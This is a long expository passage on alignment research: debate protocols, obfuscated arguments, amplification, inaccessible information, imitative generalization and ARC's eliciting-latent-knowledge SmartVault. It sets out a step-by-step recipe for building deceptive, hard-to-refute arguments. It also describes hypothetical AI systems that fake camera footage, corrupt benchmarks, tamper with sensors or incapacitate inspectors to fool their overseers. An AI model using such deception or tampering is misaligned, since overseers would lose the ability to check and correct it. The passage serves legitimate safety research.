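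The scoring rule dealt with a subtler problem, that debaters could win by overstating their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, which measures how strongly the outcome favors one forecast over the other, the honest debater loses 0.02 points in those cases but gains 5.3 points in the other 2%, for an average gain of about 0.09 points. The team therefore proposed training debaters to maximize their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

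### Cross-examination

Ambiguity was harder to fix. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the tub does not overflow, because the air no longer takes up space under the water. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but no increase occurs. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning supported the step being challenged. The honest debater had to explain all this to a layperson in a couple of sentences, which did not work reliably.

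Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but the list would have been endless. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning a version of the debater that had not seen what came later, which became cross-examination. Under the rules, a copy of each debater is saved whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy can't tell which step is under attack. If it gives a consistent meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

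The team could not save copies of human debaters, so it used two substitutes. A debater who got an unexpected answer could return to the round where the phrase first appeared and continue the debate from there. Alternatively, a teammate who had read the debate only up to that point could answer the question.

Cross-examination also made debate more powerful in theory. The original theorem covers only problems in PSPACE, which can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Beyond that limit, a computation's memory may be too large for the judge to read a full description of it, even at a single moment. A dishonest debater can describe the memory vaguely and fill in the details later to suit the honest debater's attack. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a saved copy of the opponent about any single bit, and the copy must answer without information about why the question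 was asked. The dishonest debater must therefore in effect commit to the whole computation at the start. This extends debate to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

Barnes and colleagues had doubts about how this would work in training. Both debaters are copies of the same model, so a dishonest debater has to be unpredictable to one copy of itself while agreeing with other copies. They suspected the game has no stable solution.

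### Arguments too large for either debater

Structured rounds, payments and cross-examination help an honest debater who can find the mistake in the other side's argument. By the end of 2019, the team had come across a debate in which the honest side could not find it. Barnes was playing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. The honest argument was that, without friction, the water must go equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest argument used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure in a fluid to its speed, to argue that one jet would go farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the faulty step, and under the rules an argument counted as correct if the other side could not find a flaw in it.

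The team called this the long computation problem, and the earlier example of counting primes shows how it arises. When Alice overstated the number of primes below 100, Bob won because he could count the primes in each half. Suppose instead that the range is enormous, and both debaters know the true total but have only rough estimates for the smaller ranges inside it. Alice overstates the total by 8. She adds 4 to her estimate for each half, then 2 for each quarter, and so on, until the amount she adds is much smaller than the ordinary error in the estimates. Once the ranges are small enough to count, only about eight of them contain a false figure.

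Bob has to guess which half to challenge, and each guess excludes about half of the remaining errors. After three guesses, the part he is looking at contains one error on average. After ten more, the average is about a thousandth of an error, so he will almost certainly end up at a range that Alice has counted correctly.

### Building an obfuscated argument

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often create this situation on purpose. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and said they had no fix for it. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a conclusion that both debaters know is false. A few wrong steps make it invalid, but neither debater knows which steps are wrong, and there are so many steps that a simple search is unlikely to find an error. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance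 of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with raising the general difficulty several years earlier, when they pointed out that the best moves in a debate may take more computation than any real debater has. *AI safety via debate* had also considered whether people could judge a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long. In that example, Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1,729, and the debate narrows to a single inference that the judge can check. In an obfuscated argument, Alice knows the proof is wrong but can't locate the mistake. The new finding was that people arguing in ordinary language could often produce such arguments, and that these looked much like honest ones.

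The recipe is simple enough for a person to follow:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Find a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure it says enough that, if it is false and you may assume it anyway, you can use it to support your answer.
4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
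5. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies your answer. Then defend each of those points in the same way.

Sometimes the sub-claim is true, and the dishonest debater can defend it honestly. Otherwise, the debater has gained a false assumption to build on. After enough repetitions, the debater has many false assumptions to choose from and can easily support a false conclusion.

A version in formal logic shows why the error is so hard to find. Let F be the false conclusion. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

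- A
- If A, then F

Suppose an argument for a false conclusion F rests on two claims, "A" and "if A, then F," which together imply F. If A is true, the first claim is true and the second is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in formal logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. Exactly one claim is wrong in either case, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true.

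The debater then defends the first claim with a new statement B, using the claims "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". The debater defends the second claim in the same way, with another new statement, C. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further round doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false. After ten rounds, 1,023 of the 1,024 claims are true.

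### What the judge sees

Suppose a dishonest argument of about that size has 1,000 steps and one error. The judge has time to check 20 steps and, because nobody can suggest where to look, picks them at random. The judge then has a 2% chance of finding the error. For a 90% chance, the judge would have to check 900 steps.

Now suppose the judge thinks this argument is equally likely to be the sound one or the one with an error. All 20 checked steps turn out to be correct, which would always happen with the sound argument and 98% of the time with the other. The judge's confidence that the argument is sound should rise from 50% to about 50.5%. The debaters' statements add almost nothing, because they are the same in both cases. One side says errors are so unlikely that the judge should trust the argument, and the other says there is probably an error somewhere but can't point to it.

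Rejecting every argument of this kind would not help, because honest arguments can be long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments for comparison, and each already had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The two sides barely disagreed on the individual claims at the end of a branch. The widest gap was between probabilities of almost 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. A critic could also give each of 30 independent steps a 96% chance of being right and say that the whole argument had only a 29% chance.

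Another possible sign of an obfuscated argument is that it differs from the reasoning the debater used to reach the answer. But an honest expert may have relied on intuition and shortcuts that a layperson can't check, and would then have to construct a different argument for the debate.

The judge could still tell the arguments apart if the honest debater could show that a critic would have found any flaw in an argument of this kind. The critic's failure to find one would then count in the argument's favor. But sometimes a critic could miss a flaw, or the honest debater doesn't know whether a critic would find it. At other times the debater knows that a critic would find it, but only from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to convey in a debate.

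### The RSA-2048 example

*Debate update* uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. The question is whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself. The example assumes that the debaters can't factor it, but they can find out that it isn't prime, because primality tests run quickly and don't reveal the factors.

The honest debater reports that a primality test showed the number to be composite, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The proof has two parts: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test always identifies composite numbers correctly. The dishonest debater picks a number X such that a factor seems equally likely to lie on either side of it, then argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it, so there is none at all.

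The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false but not which one. Anyone who always knew which side to challenge could factor RSA-2048 by halving the range at most about 2,000 times. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range, 40 rounds produce more than a trillion smaller ranges, at most two of which contain a factor. Someone who guesses a side in each round has less than one chance in 500 billion of ending at a false claim.

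The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the primality proof must contain a mistake that nobody can locate. As the debaters go deeper into either argument, they reach a step that one calls correct and the other calls probably correct. That step is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this case would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might well persuade the judge that finding a mistake in the primality proof would be much easier than factoring the number. One commenter asked why the judge couldn't verify every step of the honest argument. In the interview, Barnes agreed that the proof would not be very long. The example shows that the two positions can be almost symmetrical, but the case for a real problem depends on the physics arguments, where the honest and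 dishonest sides were harder to tell apart. *Debate update* gives obfuscated arguments for three questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, the same could be done for every physics question they had been studying.

### From NEXP down to MA

Like the PSPACE theorem, the NEXP result assumes unlimited computation, which nobody expected real debaters to have. The hope was that a trained model could represent a problem cleverly enough to work through an argument far too large to write out, and unpack only the disputed part for the judge. Barnes and Christiano now called this hope overly optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial computation, they wrote, people can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

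If an honest debater has no idea where the flaw in an argument lies, debate reduces to the complexity class MA (Merlin–Arthur). In MA, Merlin, who has unlimited computation, writes a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur, who has polynomial time and may flip coins, checks it. The debater's choice of which branch to attack is no better than random, so the rules could replace the debater with a coin flip. That leaves one agent who writes an argument and a checker who tests random parts of it or reads it all. MA is NP with coin flips added, and a single agent supplying evidence could already reach NP. On this analysis, the opponent, who was supposed to lift debate from NP to PSPACE, adds very little.

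The equivalence is fairly clear when every step of an argument has to hold, but less clear when the argument has several routes to its conclusion and needs only one of them. Barnes told Filan that the proofs had become a headache and that the team was still not sure it had got everything right, so the bound is an informed judgment about most cases rather than a finished theorem.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, explains the problem in terms of how much work a debate takes. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 100 quick steps that people can't judge, but could follow if the system expanded each one into 100 simpler steps. Writing out every expansion takes 10,000 steps. In a debate, the opponent names the one quick step that is wrong and the system expands only that one, for a total of 200. But the system can arrange the quick steps so that exactly one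 is wrong and neither side knows which. The opponent then has to check the expansion of every step, which brings the total back to 10,000.

In July 2020, Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* compared several safety proposals by how hard a problem they could solve with perfectly trained models. One form of amplification, in which messages can point to other messages of any length, could solve every problem that any computer program can decide. A commenter raised a more general objection than the December report would a few months later, which was that nobody can build a machine that solves such problems efficiently. The safety arguments describe perfectly trained models, so they do not establish that any model people can build would be safe. Another commenter thought the ideal case was still useful to understand, just as it is reassuring to have a proof that a learning algorithm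 reaches the best solution given unlimited data and computation. Obfuscated arguments are one way the ideal case can mislead, since a strategy that always loses to an opponent with unlimited computation may still usually beat a limited one.

Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that an objection about complexity classes might seem academic, but said the problem it describes had caused serious trouble in their debates. An expert often has good reason to be 90% sure of something, but can much less often write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies that confidence and that a layperson can check at every step. The expert's reasoning is short because it uses concepts that the expert may trust from years of experience. The argument becomes very long when it is translated into a layperson's terms, and if it contains a mistake, the expert may no longer be able to find it.

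### The same problem in amplification

Amplification relies on splitting questions into parts, so a similar problem can arise even though it has no dishonest opponent. When a commenter asked how the problem would affect amplification, Barnes replied that the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting a question that produces some sub-questions the model can't answer. The resulting tree of sub-questions can lead to a wrong answer while looking just like a good tree that leads to a right one. The only sure way to tell them apart is to expand the whole tree, which amplification was supposed to avoid.

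The obfuscated arguments problem extends Yudkowsky's worry that the people in a tree might carry out a plan none of them understood. If Barnes was right, even someone who knew that the tree's answer was wrong might be unable to find out why. The argument does not assume that anyone in the tree is malicious, although a bad decomposition seems more likely if training rewards answers that look well supported.

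There is less evidence of the obfuscated arguments problem in amplification than in debate. Barnes and Christiano did not test any amplification trees. Barnes planned a fuller post on the subject, but a later reader could not find it. In the interview, Barnes worried about playing "too fast and loose" with analogies between the two methods. Still, Christiano had always meant amplification to handle trees much too large for anyone to inspect, so a limit on what people can trust without full inspection would be a fundamental problem for the method.

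### What debate could still check

Barnes and Christiano thought people could still trust a debate argument if a random search would find any flaw in it. Two kinds of argument meet this condition.

One kind of argument is small enough to check completely. Both debaters write out their whole argument, and a model trained to imitate a human judge reads every step. The argument can be far too long for a person to read, but it must be small compared with the computation available for training.

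The other kind is robust, meaning its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are. Suppose the 1,000-step argument can fail only if at least 100 steps are wrong. If it has failed, 20 random checks will find at least one error about 88% of the time, compared with 2% for the fragile version. An argument from many independent pieces of evidence can be robust, but a mathematical proof usually isn't, because one bad step can invalidate it.

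They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument small or robust enough to check by debate. They saw two ways to supervise a system that makes such decisions. One was to look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, which later debate protocols attempt to do. The other was to find reasons to trust what a model has learned from its training data without checking each conclusion by debate. They were already considering a method called learning the prior for this purpose.

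### Objections from readers

Several readers proposed ways around the problem. One suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes called this the obvious next step but doubted that it would always work. For example, a physicist who has solved many problems in two ways might feel that one approach will get messy and the other will stay clean. That feeling is a good reason for suspicion, but it is hard to defend step by step to someone without the same experience.

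Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate, in language the judge can understand. Each could then quote the other's text, and the honest debater could point to a contradiction or an unsupported statement. Barnes agreed that this works and said the team would probably run debates in a similar way in practice. But the debaters have to be able to write the whole argument down, so the method stays within the complexity class MA. Barnes conceded that the obfuscated arguments problem limits how far debate can go more than it prevents debate from working on ordinary questions.

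A third commenter thought the analysis missed most real disagreements. In this view, people who argue about religion or politics usually start from different assumptions and use them to dismiss each other's evidence, so comparing their arguments step by step would not settle anything. The objection applies better to human disputes than to the debates in the OpenAI experiments, where both debaters knew the right answer and one was assigned to defend the wrong one. It is still relevant to the judge, who also brings assumptions to the debate.

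Commenting on the earlier account of the 2019 experiments, a reader raised the broader worry that training might produce debaters who are good at convincing people whether or not they are telling the truth. Someone replied that only experiments with human judges could show how serious this was. Obfuscated arguments add a difficulty that even a perfectly rational judge would face, because the transcript may not contain the information needed to decide.

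### How strong the evidence was

*Debate update* gives worked examples but no win rates. The researchers built the arguments themselves on a small set of physics questions and decided by inspection that nobody could easily find the flaws. When a commenter asked if they had shown the arguments to other experts, Barnes said they had not done so systematically and would like someone to try. In the interview with Filan, Barnes said the team had "eyeballed" the arguments, called the work "really not very solid", and did not think it should necessarily convince anyone else.

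Physics may also be an unusual subject, because its problems often have one right answer and several plausible ways to get a wrong one, and a conclusion can depend on a long chain of steps. The honest debaters may not have found the most robust arguments available. In the iceberg debate, for example, the honest side would probably have lost if the judge had examined one particular claim, because the debater had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. A better-prepared debater might have reorganized the argument.

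No AI systems took part, and obfuscated arguments could be a bigger or smaller problem with trained models than with people. Barnes pointed out that it would be little comfort if people failed to build such arguments in a larger study. People don't usually think that way, but models trained on many debates could become very good at it. On the other hand, a model might have a better sense than a human expert of which half of an argument to distrust, and the problem arises only when the honest side can't tell which half that is.

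The experiments showed that the problem can occur in ordinary-language debates, but not how often it would occur in the debates that matter for supervising AI. Barnes and Christiano had fixed the earlier failures by changing the rules, but they came to think that no rule change would fix this one, so they stopped working on the rules and turned to other approaches.

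## Knowledge that amplification and debate cannot reach

Another limit on amplification and debate, besides obfuscated arguments, is that a model may have no chain of reasons to offer for what it knows. A model can learn something from a billion examples and use it reliably without keeping any record of why it is true. A helper or debater then cannot justify it, because finding the justification would mean repeating the training.

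### The translation example

Dai proposed translation as an example, which Christiano remembered discussing at a workshop in about 2016. Someone who has seen many English phrases next to their French translations learns to predict how a new phrase will translate. They may be able to use that skill only by reading a sentence and translating it, so they can't pass it on in pieces. Christiano accepted this loss in *universality and security amplification*, even though after enough rounds the system might have no knowledge of French and could suggest only consulting a dictionary.

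The task is even harder if nobody in the tree is bilingual. A neural network can learn to translate from a vast amount of text, and a tree of people who know only English would have to match its translations using the same text.

In a later comment thread, Dai argued that even a tree of expert translators would struggle to match a translation program. Dai could think of only one way to do it, which was for each translator to act as a "human neuron", calculating one small part of the program's network and ignoring what the words meant. Christiano thought the tree could instead work out the meaning of the source text and then express it in the other language. H could ask whether a phrase is an idiom, which grammatical rule might have produced it, and where similar phrases appear in a database.

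Dai asked to see this done on a subtly ambiguous English sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. Christiano's tree split the sentence in two at every possible point, listed plausible meanings for each half, and rated the combinations, which produced one reading. Christiano was not sure the tree could find the other without a very large database search, and said that working through the whole tree would be exponentially slow.

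Dai also asked how the tree would learn from its mistakes. When a customer sends back a bad translation, training can adjust each part of a neural network according to how much it contributed to the error. A commenter suggested that a tree could start from the corrected translation and work backward to find how each sub-answer should have differed. Dai replied that programmers can debug translation software this way because they can tell whether an intermediate result makes sense, but that people who see only fragments of the task can't rely on that intuition.

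### Why a tree cannot repeat the training

In 2016, Christiano hoped the learning could take place inside the tree. To find out what a phrase means, H would ask what each half of the text suggests, and the helpers would keep dividing the text until each had a single example. In the comments on *My research methodology* (2021), he explained that the main problem with this plan is the size of the intermediate results, such as a summary of the evidence in each half. They are too large for the model to memorize and take too much computation to reproduce when someone asks a question.

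If the text contains 2³⁰ sentence pairs, or about a billion, halving it 30 times produces a tree with about two billion questions. The model that stands in for the helpers must be able to report what any half of the data shows. It could store the answers, but it would need about two billion summaries for each question people might ask about the language. It could also work out an answer on request, but at the top of the tree this means reading half a billion pairs each time. A network trained directly on the text avoids both problems, because training keeps the finished skill and discards the steps that led to it.

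### Ascription universality

Christiano wanted to know whether a tree or a debate could match everything that any trained model knows, beyond how to translate. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he tried to define this property, which he called ascription universality. A question-answering system A has it if it is better informed than any simpler computation C.

Comparing A and C requires ascribing beliefs to each. An observer can ask A what it believes. C might be a chess program that only outputs moves, but the observer can assume that it is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the value of a pawn. Christiano required A to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to C, rather than trying to choose the right method.

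He then needed to say what makes one set of beliefs better informed than another. Let 𝔼 be the expectations of the person making the comparison, 𝔼¹ those of A, and 𝔼² those ascribed to C. A's beliefs dominate C's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Suppose A and C each estimate the chance that a bridge will collapse. If A dominates C, a person who learns that A puts the chance at 70% and C puts it at 40% should settle on 70%, because they expect A to have already taken account of everything C knows. A is universal if it dominates every C when given only slightly more computing power than C has. A universal overseer would be very useful because, if C designed a computer with a backdoor that an attacker could use, the overseer would know about the backdoor.

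Dai objected that A would also have to know everything the person making the comparison knows, even a random number they had just thought of. Christiano regarded this as a flaw in a preliminary definition. He was more concerned about which computations would be hard to dominate, and considered programs that a search selects for predicting past data well.

If such a program reasons from axioms, a tree can follow its deductions and conclude that the axioms are probably true because they explain the data. A program that simulates a room atom by atom is harder to interpret. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but only as facts about atoms. The tree needs what Christiano called a bridging hypothesis, which relates facts about atoms to facts about people. He hoped the tree could recognize a good one because it would explain what people already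 knew about Alice and Bob.

Other programs might use methods that work for reasons no one understands. Christiano imagined one that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers under certain constraints. The tree can check that the forecasts are good, but it also has to determine what the rest of the table means and whether it is reliable. He worried much more about opaque programs like this than about AI systems that design other systems for reasons they can explain.

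### Inaccessible information

In 2020, Christiano put the problem in terms of what training can get a model to report. He called information accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that answers checkable questions correctly would also report that information correctly. What Alice is thinking is an example of inaccessible information. People can check a model's prediction of what she will say, and predicting well may require a detailed representation of her thoughts. But nobody can check a report of those thoughts, and training the model to predict her words does not train it to report what she is thinking.

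Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) describes a hypothetical world with machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary observations, and it accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead. They can check each prediction by looking at the sky, but the network does not give them a theory of gravity.

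One response is to train the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts and penalize implausible or inconsistent answers, but a model could pass this test by working out which answer its trainers would rate most highly. That may be easier to learn than describing its own representation of Alice, because a capable model can already predict how people will react. A model that predicted ratings and a model that described its own representation would both score well, and the trainers might have little control over which one they got.

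Relying only on accessible information can make an organization less competitive. Christiano compared such an organization to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. The company would use up whatever it didn't measure, such as customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. An AI system that could also plan with inaccessible information would have a large advantage. The limit can also hinder good goals more than bad ones. To pursue human flourishing, people need to know specifically how well things are really going, while a dangerous system needs only some accessible goal that is easier to achieve with more power, such as making paperclips.

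*My research methodology* combines these points in a story about how amplification and debate could both fail. An AI system watches a large amount of video and learns a model of the physical world that predicts what cameras will show, as well as things the cameras can't see, such as what code a computer is running. These predictions are valuable, and developers have no good substitute. Finding the model took far more computation than the AI can use to answer a question, so a tree of helpers can't reconstruct it, nor can a debater justify it step by step.

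If the developers refuse to use the model because they can't verify it, they fall behind competitors who use it. If they trust it to plan, the AI may find a plan in which computers out of view take control of the cameras and show convincing fake footage. People watching the predicted video will rate the plan highly because they don't know what those computers are doing, and amplification gives them no way to find out.

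The story depends on the inaccessible knowledge being valuable enough to decide who wins, and on nobody finding another way to reach it. Christiano did not know how to reach it, and thought it unlikely that amplification or debate could solve alignment on their own, however far developers scaled them up. He still considered amplification the best concrete strategy available. One reviewer of his argument was more pessimistic and suspected that any method for extracting such knowledge would either make the system less capable or create a new weakness.

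### Imitative generalization

A month later, Christiano proposed learning the prior as a way around the problem. Barnes (2021) explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, and the method is now usually called imitative generalization. Ordinary training searches for a network that fits the data, but people may not understand what the network has learned. Imitative generalization instead searches for a description of the world that people can read and that helps them predict the same data.

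Call the description z. It might be a set of instructions, a list of facts or a statistical model. The data D consists of questions x with known answers y, and the aim is to answer a new set of questions, D′, that may differ from those in D. The best description is

z* = argmax over z of [ log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z) ]

where the sum covers every pair (x, y) in D. Prior(z) is how plausible people find the description before they see the data, and P(y | x, z) is the probability they give to answer y if they assume the description is true. Adding the two logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the prior by the likelihood, as in Bayes' rule. The procedure has four steps:

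1. People judge the plausibility of many descriptions, and a model learns to predict their judgments.
2. People judge how likely various answers are, given a description, and a model learns to predict these judgments too.
3. A search looks for the z with the highest total. As it moves to new descriptions, people supply more judgments so that both models stay accurate.
4. People use z* to answer a random sample of the questions in D′, and a model learns to answer the rest as they would.

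Barnes illustrated this with photographs of dogs. The people labeling them don't know what a husky looks like, and every husky in D is standing on snow. In D′, some huskies are on grass. A network trained on D might learn that a husky is any picture with a lot of white in the lower half, and so fail to recognize the huskies on grass.

In a made-up example, D has 100 photographs, half of which show huskies. With either a description of the dog or the rule about white pixels, people give each correct label a probability of 90%. With a third description, which states only that a husky is a dog, they give it 50%.

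| Description z | Prior | Log prior | Log-likelihood of 100 labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf | 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 | −10.5 | −17.4 |
| A husky is a picture whose lower half is mostly white | 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | −10.5 | −22.0 |
| A husky is a dog | 1 in 10 | −2.3 | −69.3 | −71.6 |

The "wolf-like dog" description and the white-pixel rule fit the data equally well, but people find the pixel rule 100 times less plausible, so the search selects the dog description. Someone who reads that description will recognize a husky on grass. Generalizing from old photographs to new ones therefore depends on human judgment, and the models only have to imitate people on questions like those they were trained on.

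Rare failures remain a problem. One commenter imagined a model trained on N human answers and then used to answer 10N more questions. If each answer had a 1/(10N) chance of being catastrophic, the failure would probably go unnoticed in training and then cause harm in use. Christiano agreed and said his proposal would have to be combined with other methods, such as adversarial training.

For harder subjects, z might be as long as a library, too much for anyone to read. Christiano suggested having two models debate what to predict if everything in z were true, quoting only the relevant passages. Imitative generalization therefore adds to amplification and debate but still depends on them. It also requires them to reproduce sensible judgments of plausibility, which is somewhat harder than answering questions correctly.

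Text may be a poor format for some knowledge, such as how proteins fold. Barnes considered making z a neural network with notes attached, for example that one neuron detects dogs' ears. People could then use the network's vision without describing every edge and patch of color in words. The notes might be wrong, but someone who saw that the "husky" neuron responded to snow and ignored ears and fur could reject the label as implausible. This resembles the microscope AI proposal, in which people study what a trained network has learned and use that knowledge themselves instead of running the network.

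The approach might also not be competitive, because searching for a readable description could be much harder than training an ordinary network. Barnes called the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm. *Notes on learning the prior*, which discusses problems Irving raised in 2022, likewise treats it as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan. Christiano was more hopeful in 2020. He no longer saw any particular obstacle as likely to defeat amplification and debate, though he thought the approach could still fail for philosophical or technical reasons.

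### A description with only atoms in it

By March 2021, Christiano had found a case where the most obvious versions of imitative generalization failed. Suppose the AI learns an extremely detailed model of the world in terms of atoms and predicts people's behavior by simulating the atoms they are made of. It also learns a simple way to read the training data from the simulation, for instance by looking up the bits stored in a simulated computer, so it never has to learn which atoms make up a person or a camera.

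Any z that lets people predict the video must contain the facts about atoms. Now add a bridging hypothesis, b, that connects the atoms to familiar objects. The log prior of the longer description is

log prior(z and b) = log prior(z) + log prior(b | z)

The last term is negative unless people are certain of b. If they give it a chance of 1 in 1,000, the score falls by 6.9. The likelihood does not rise to make up for this, because people could already predict every pixel without b. The search therefore leaves b out. With the resulting description, people can predict exactly what the camera will record but can't tell whether someone has tampered with the camera.

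In 2019, Christiano hoped that a bridging hypothesis would be justified by explaining facts about the people in the room. In the new case, the shortcut for reading the data already explains everything in the data, so the bridging hypothesis explains nothing more.

Christiano's story was impossible as he had told it, because a computer can't run an atom-by-atom simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But the difficulty remained when he made the story more realistic. A model might describe some parts of the world roughly and still use concepts that are lower-level than people's, or alien to them. The best description could then leave out how it connects to the things people ask about. Christiano concluded that this could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing the method. The same counterexample later helped to shape the problem of eliciting latent knowledge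 (ELK), which is to train a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer.

### Shah's question

In a comment on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah recalled people, probably including Christiano, saying early on that an amplification tree would struggle to translate if its members knew only one of the languages, or to reproduce a flash of insight. He thought the argument about inaccessible information mostly stated this objection more clearly and generally. He asked what had made the argument convincing enough for Christiano to start work on a different algorithm.

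Christiano replied that in 2016 he had thought a tree might be able to do the learning itself, and that the main open question was whether it would stay aligned as it learned. He still didn't think it was "super obvious" that this approach must fail, and said nobody had written up a very clean argument against it. He said the main difficulty was how large the intermediate results were and how many resources they required. Even if a model could memorize them, very large trees would probably fail because of obfuscated arguments. By early 2018 he had come to believe that amplification needed fundamental extra ingredients, which is relevant to judging how much outside critics influenced him.

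Shah was right that the translation example already contained the objection. Christiano later explained why giving the tree the same text would not be enough to answer it. But his explanation depends on how much a model can memorize and recompute, and he supported it by reasoning about imagined systems, without a proof or measurements of real ones.

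## The worst-case method and eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano's argument about inaccessible information relied on imagined AI systems, and he defended this approach in *My research methodology*. Most techniques for keeping AI safe depend on what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano wanted a technique that would work regardless. He was trying to prevent what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction.

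### Alternating between algorithms and failure stories

In the worst-case method, Christiano thinks of a training algorithm that might produce a safe and competitive system. He then looks for a plausible story in which that algorithm produces a system that is egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive. One such story is enough to reject the algorithm, even if its events are unlikely.

Christiano's simplest example is training on human feedback, in which people rate predicted videos and the AI searches for plans whose videos would earn high ratings. As in his story about inaccessible information, the search finds a plan that fakes the camera footage. He didn't know whether or when this would happen, but it was consistent with everything he knew about the world. He tests such stories by adding detail. For instance, people might ask the AI to design a computing cluster, and it might corrupt the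 benchmarks they use to measure the cluster's performance.

He rejected amplification in the same way, because of inaccessible information. He then rejected the simplest form of imitative generalization because its description of the world could mention only atoms.

A commenter put the goal in logical form, as the claim that some algorithm x is safe in every plausible world y:

∃x ∀y Safe(x, y)

Because nobody can check every world, the researcher keeps a list of worlds in which earlier algorithms failed, looks for an algorithm that works in all of them, and then looks for a new world in which it fails. The search ends when nobody can think of another such world, which doesn't prove that none exists.

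Christiano expected the worst-case method to be faster than running experiments, because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. He could also work with simple, extreme cases, since the algorithm has to handle those too. And a successful algorithm would have a good chance of working even if he was wrong about what future AI would look like.

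He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no known failure story at 25% to 50%. He thought a failed search would probably still turn up simple situations in which misalignment seemed inevitable, which would also be worth knowing. In his experience, researchers in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. He also felt that good design should rule out egregious misalignment. He compared it to a malicious file that, when unzipped, makes the computer record every keystroke and send the record to a stranger. Careful programming should prevent that, whatever the facts about compression. A commenter objected that nobody could yet sketch the equivalent of careful programming for AI.

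Feasibility was one of Christiano's biggest concerns. He expected convincing arguments and some years of unsuccessful attempts to find a failure story, rather than a proof of safety. Experiments would then have to settle questions such as whether the safe method cost 1.01 times as much as the unsafe one or 101 times as much. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experimental work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and experimental research to go on at the same time.

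### ARC and the SmartVault

On April 27, 2021, Christiano announced that he was now working full-time on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a new non-profit (*Announcing the alignment research center*, 2021). That December, ARC published its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). *ARC is hiring!*, a notice for a hiring round in early 2022, lists only two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu. Their co-author Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. In the announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC described the report's main contribution as a range of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems hard.

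The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and machinery that can stop even a very sophisticated thief. The owner can watch the camera's video but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI operates it. The core of the AI is a predictor, a model that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good.

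Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. A sequence might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would look just like a video of a safe diamond. But the predictor must have taken the tampering into account to predict what the camera would show. Latent knowledge is information like this that a model uses to make its predictions but that doesn't appear in them.

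More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them, because a more capable AI might fool them all and the owner would be in a permanent race against it. Sending someone to look at the diamond is no safer in the worst case, because the AI could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself.

### Two reporters with the same training score

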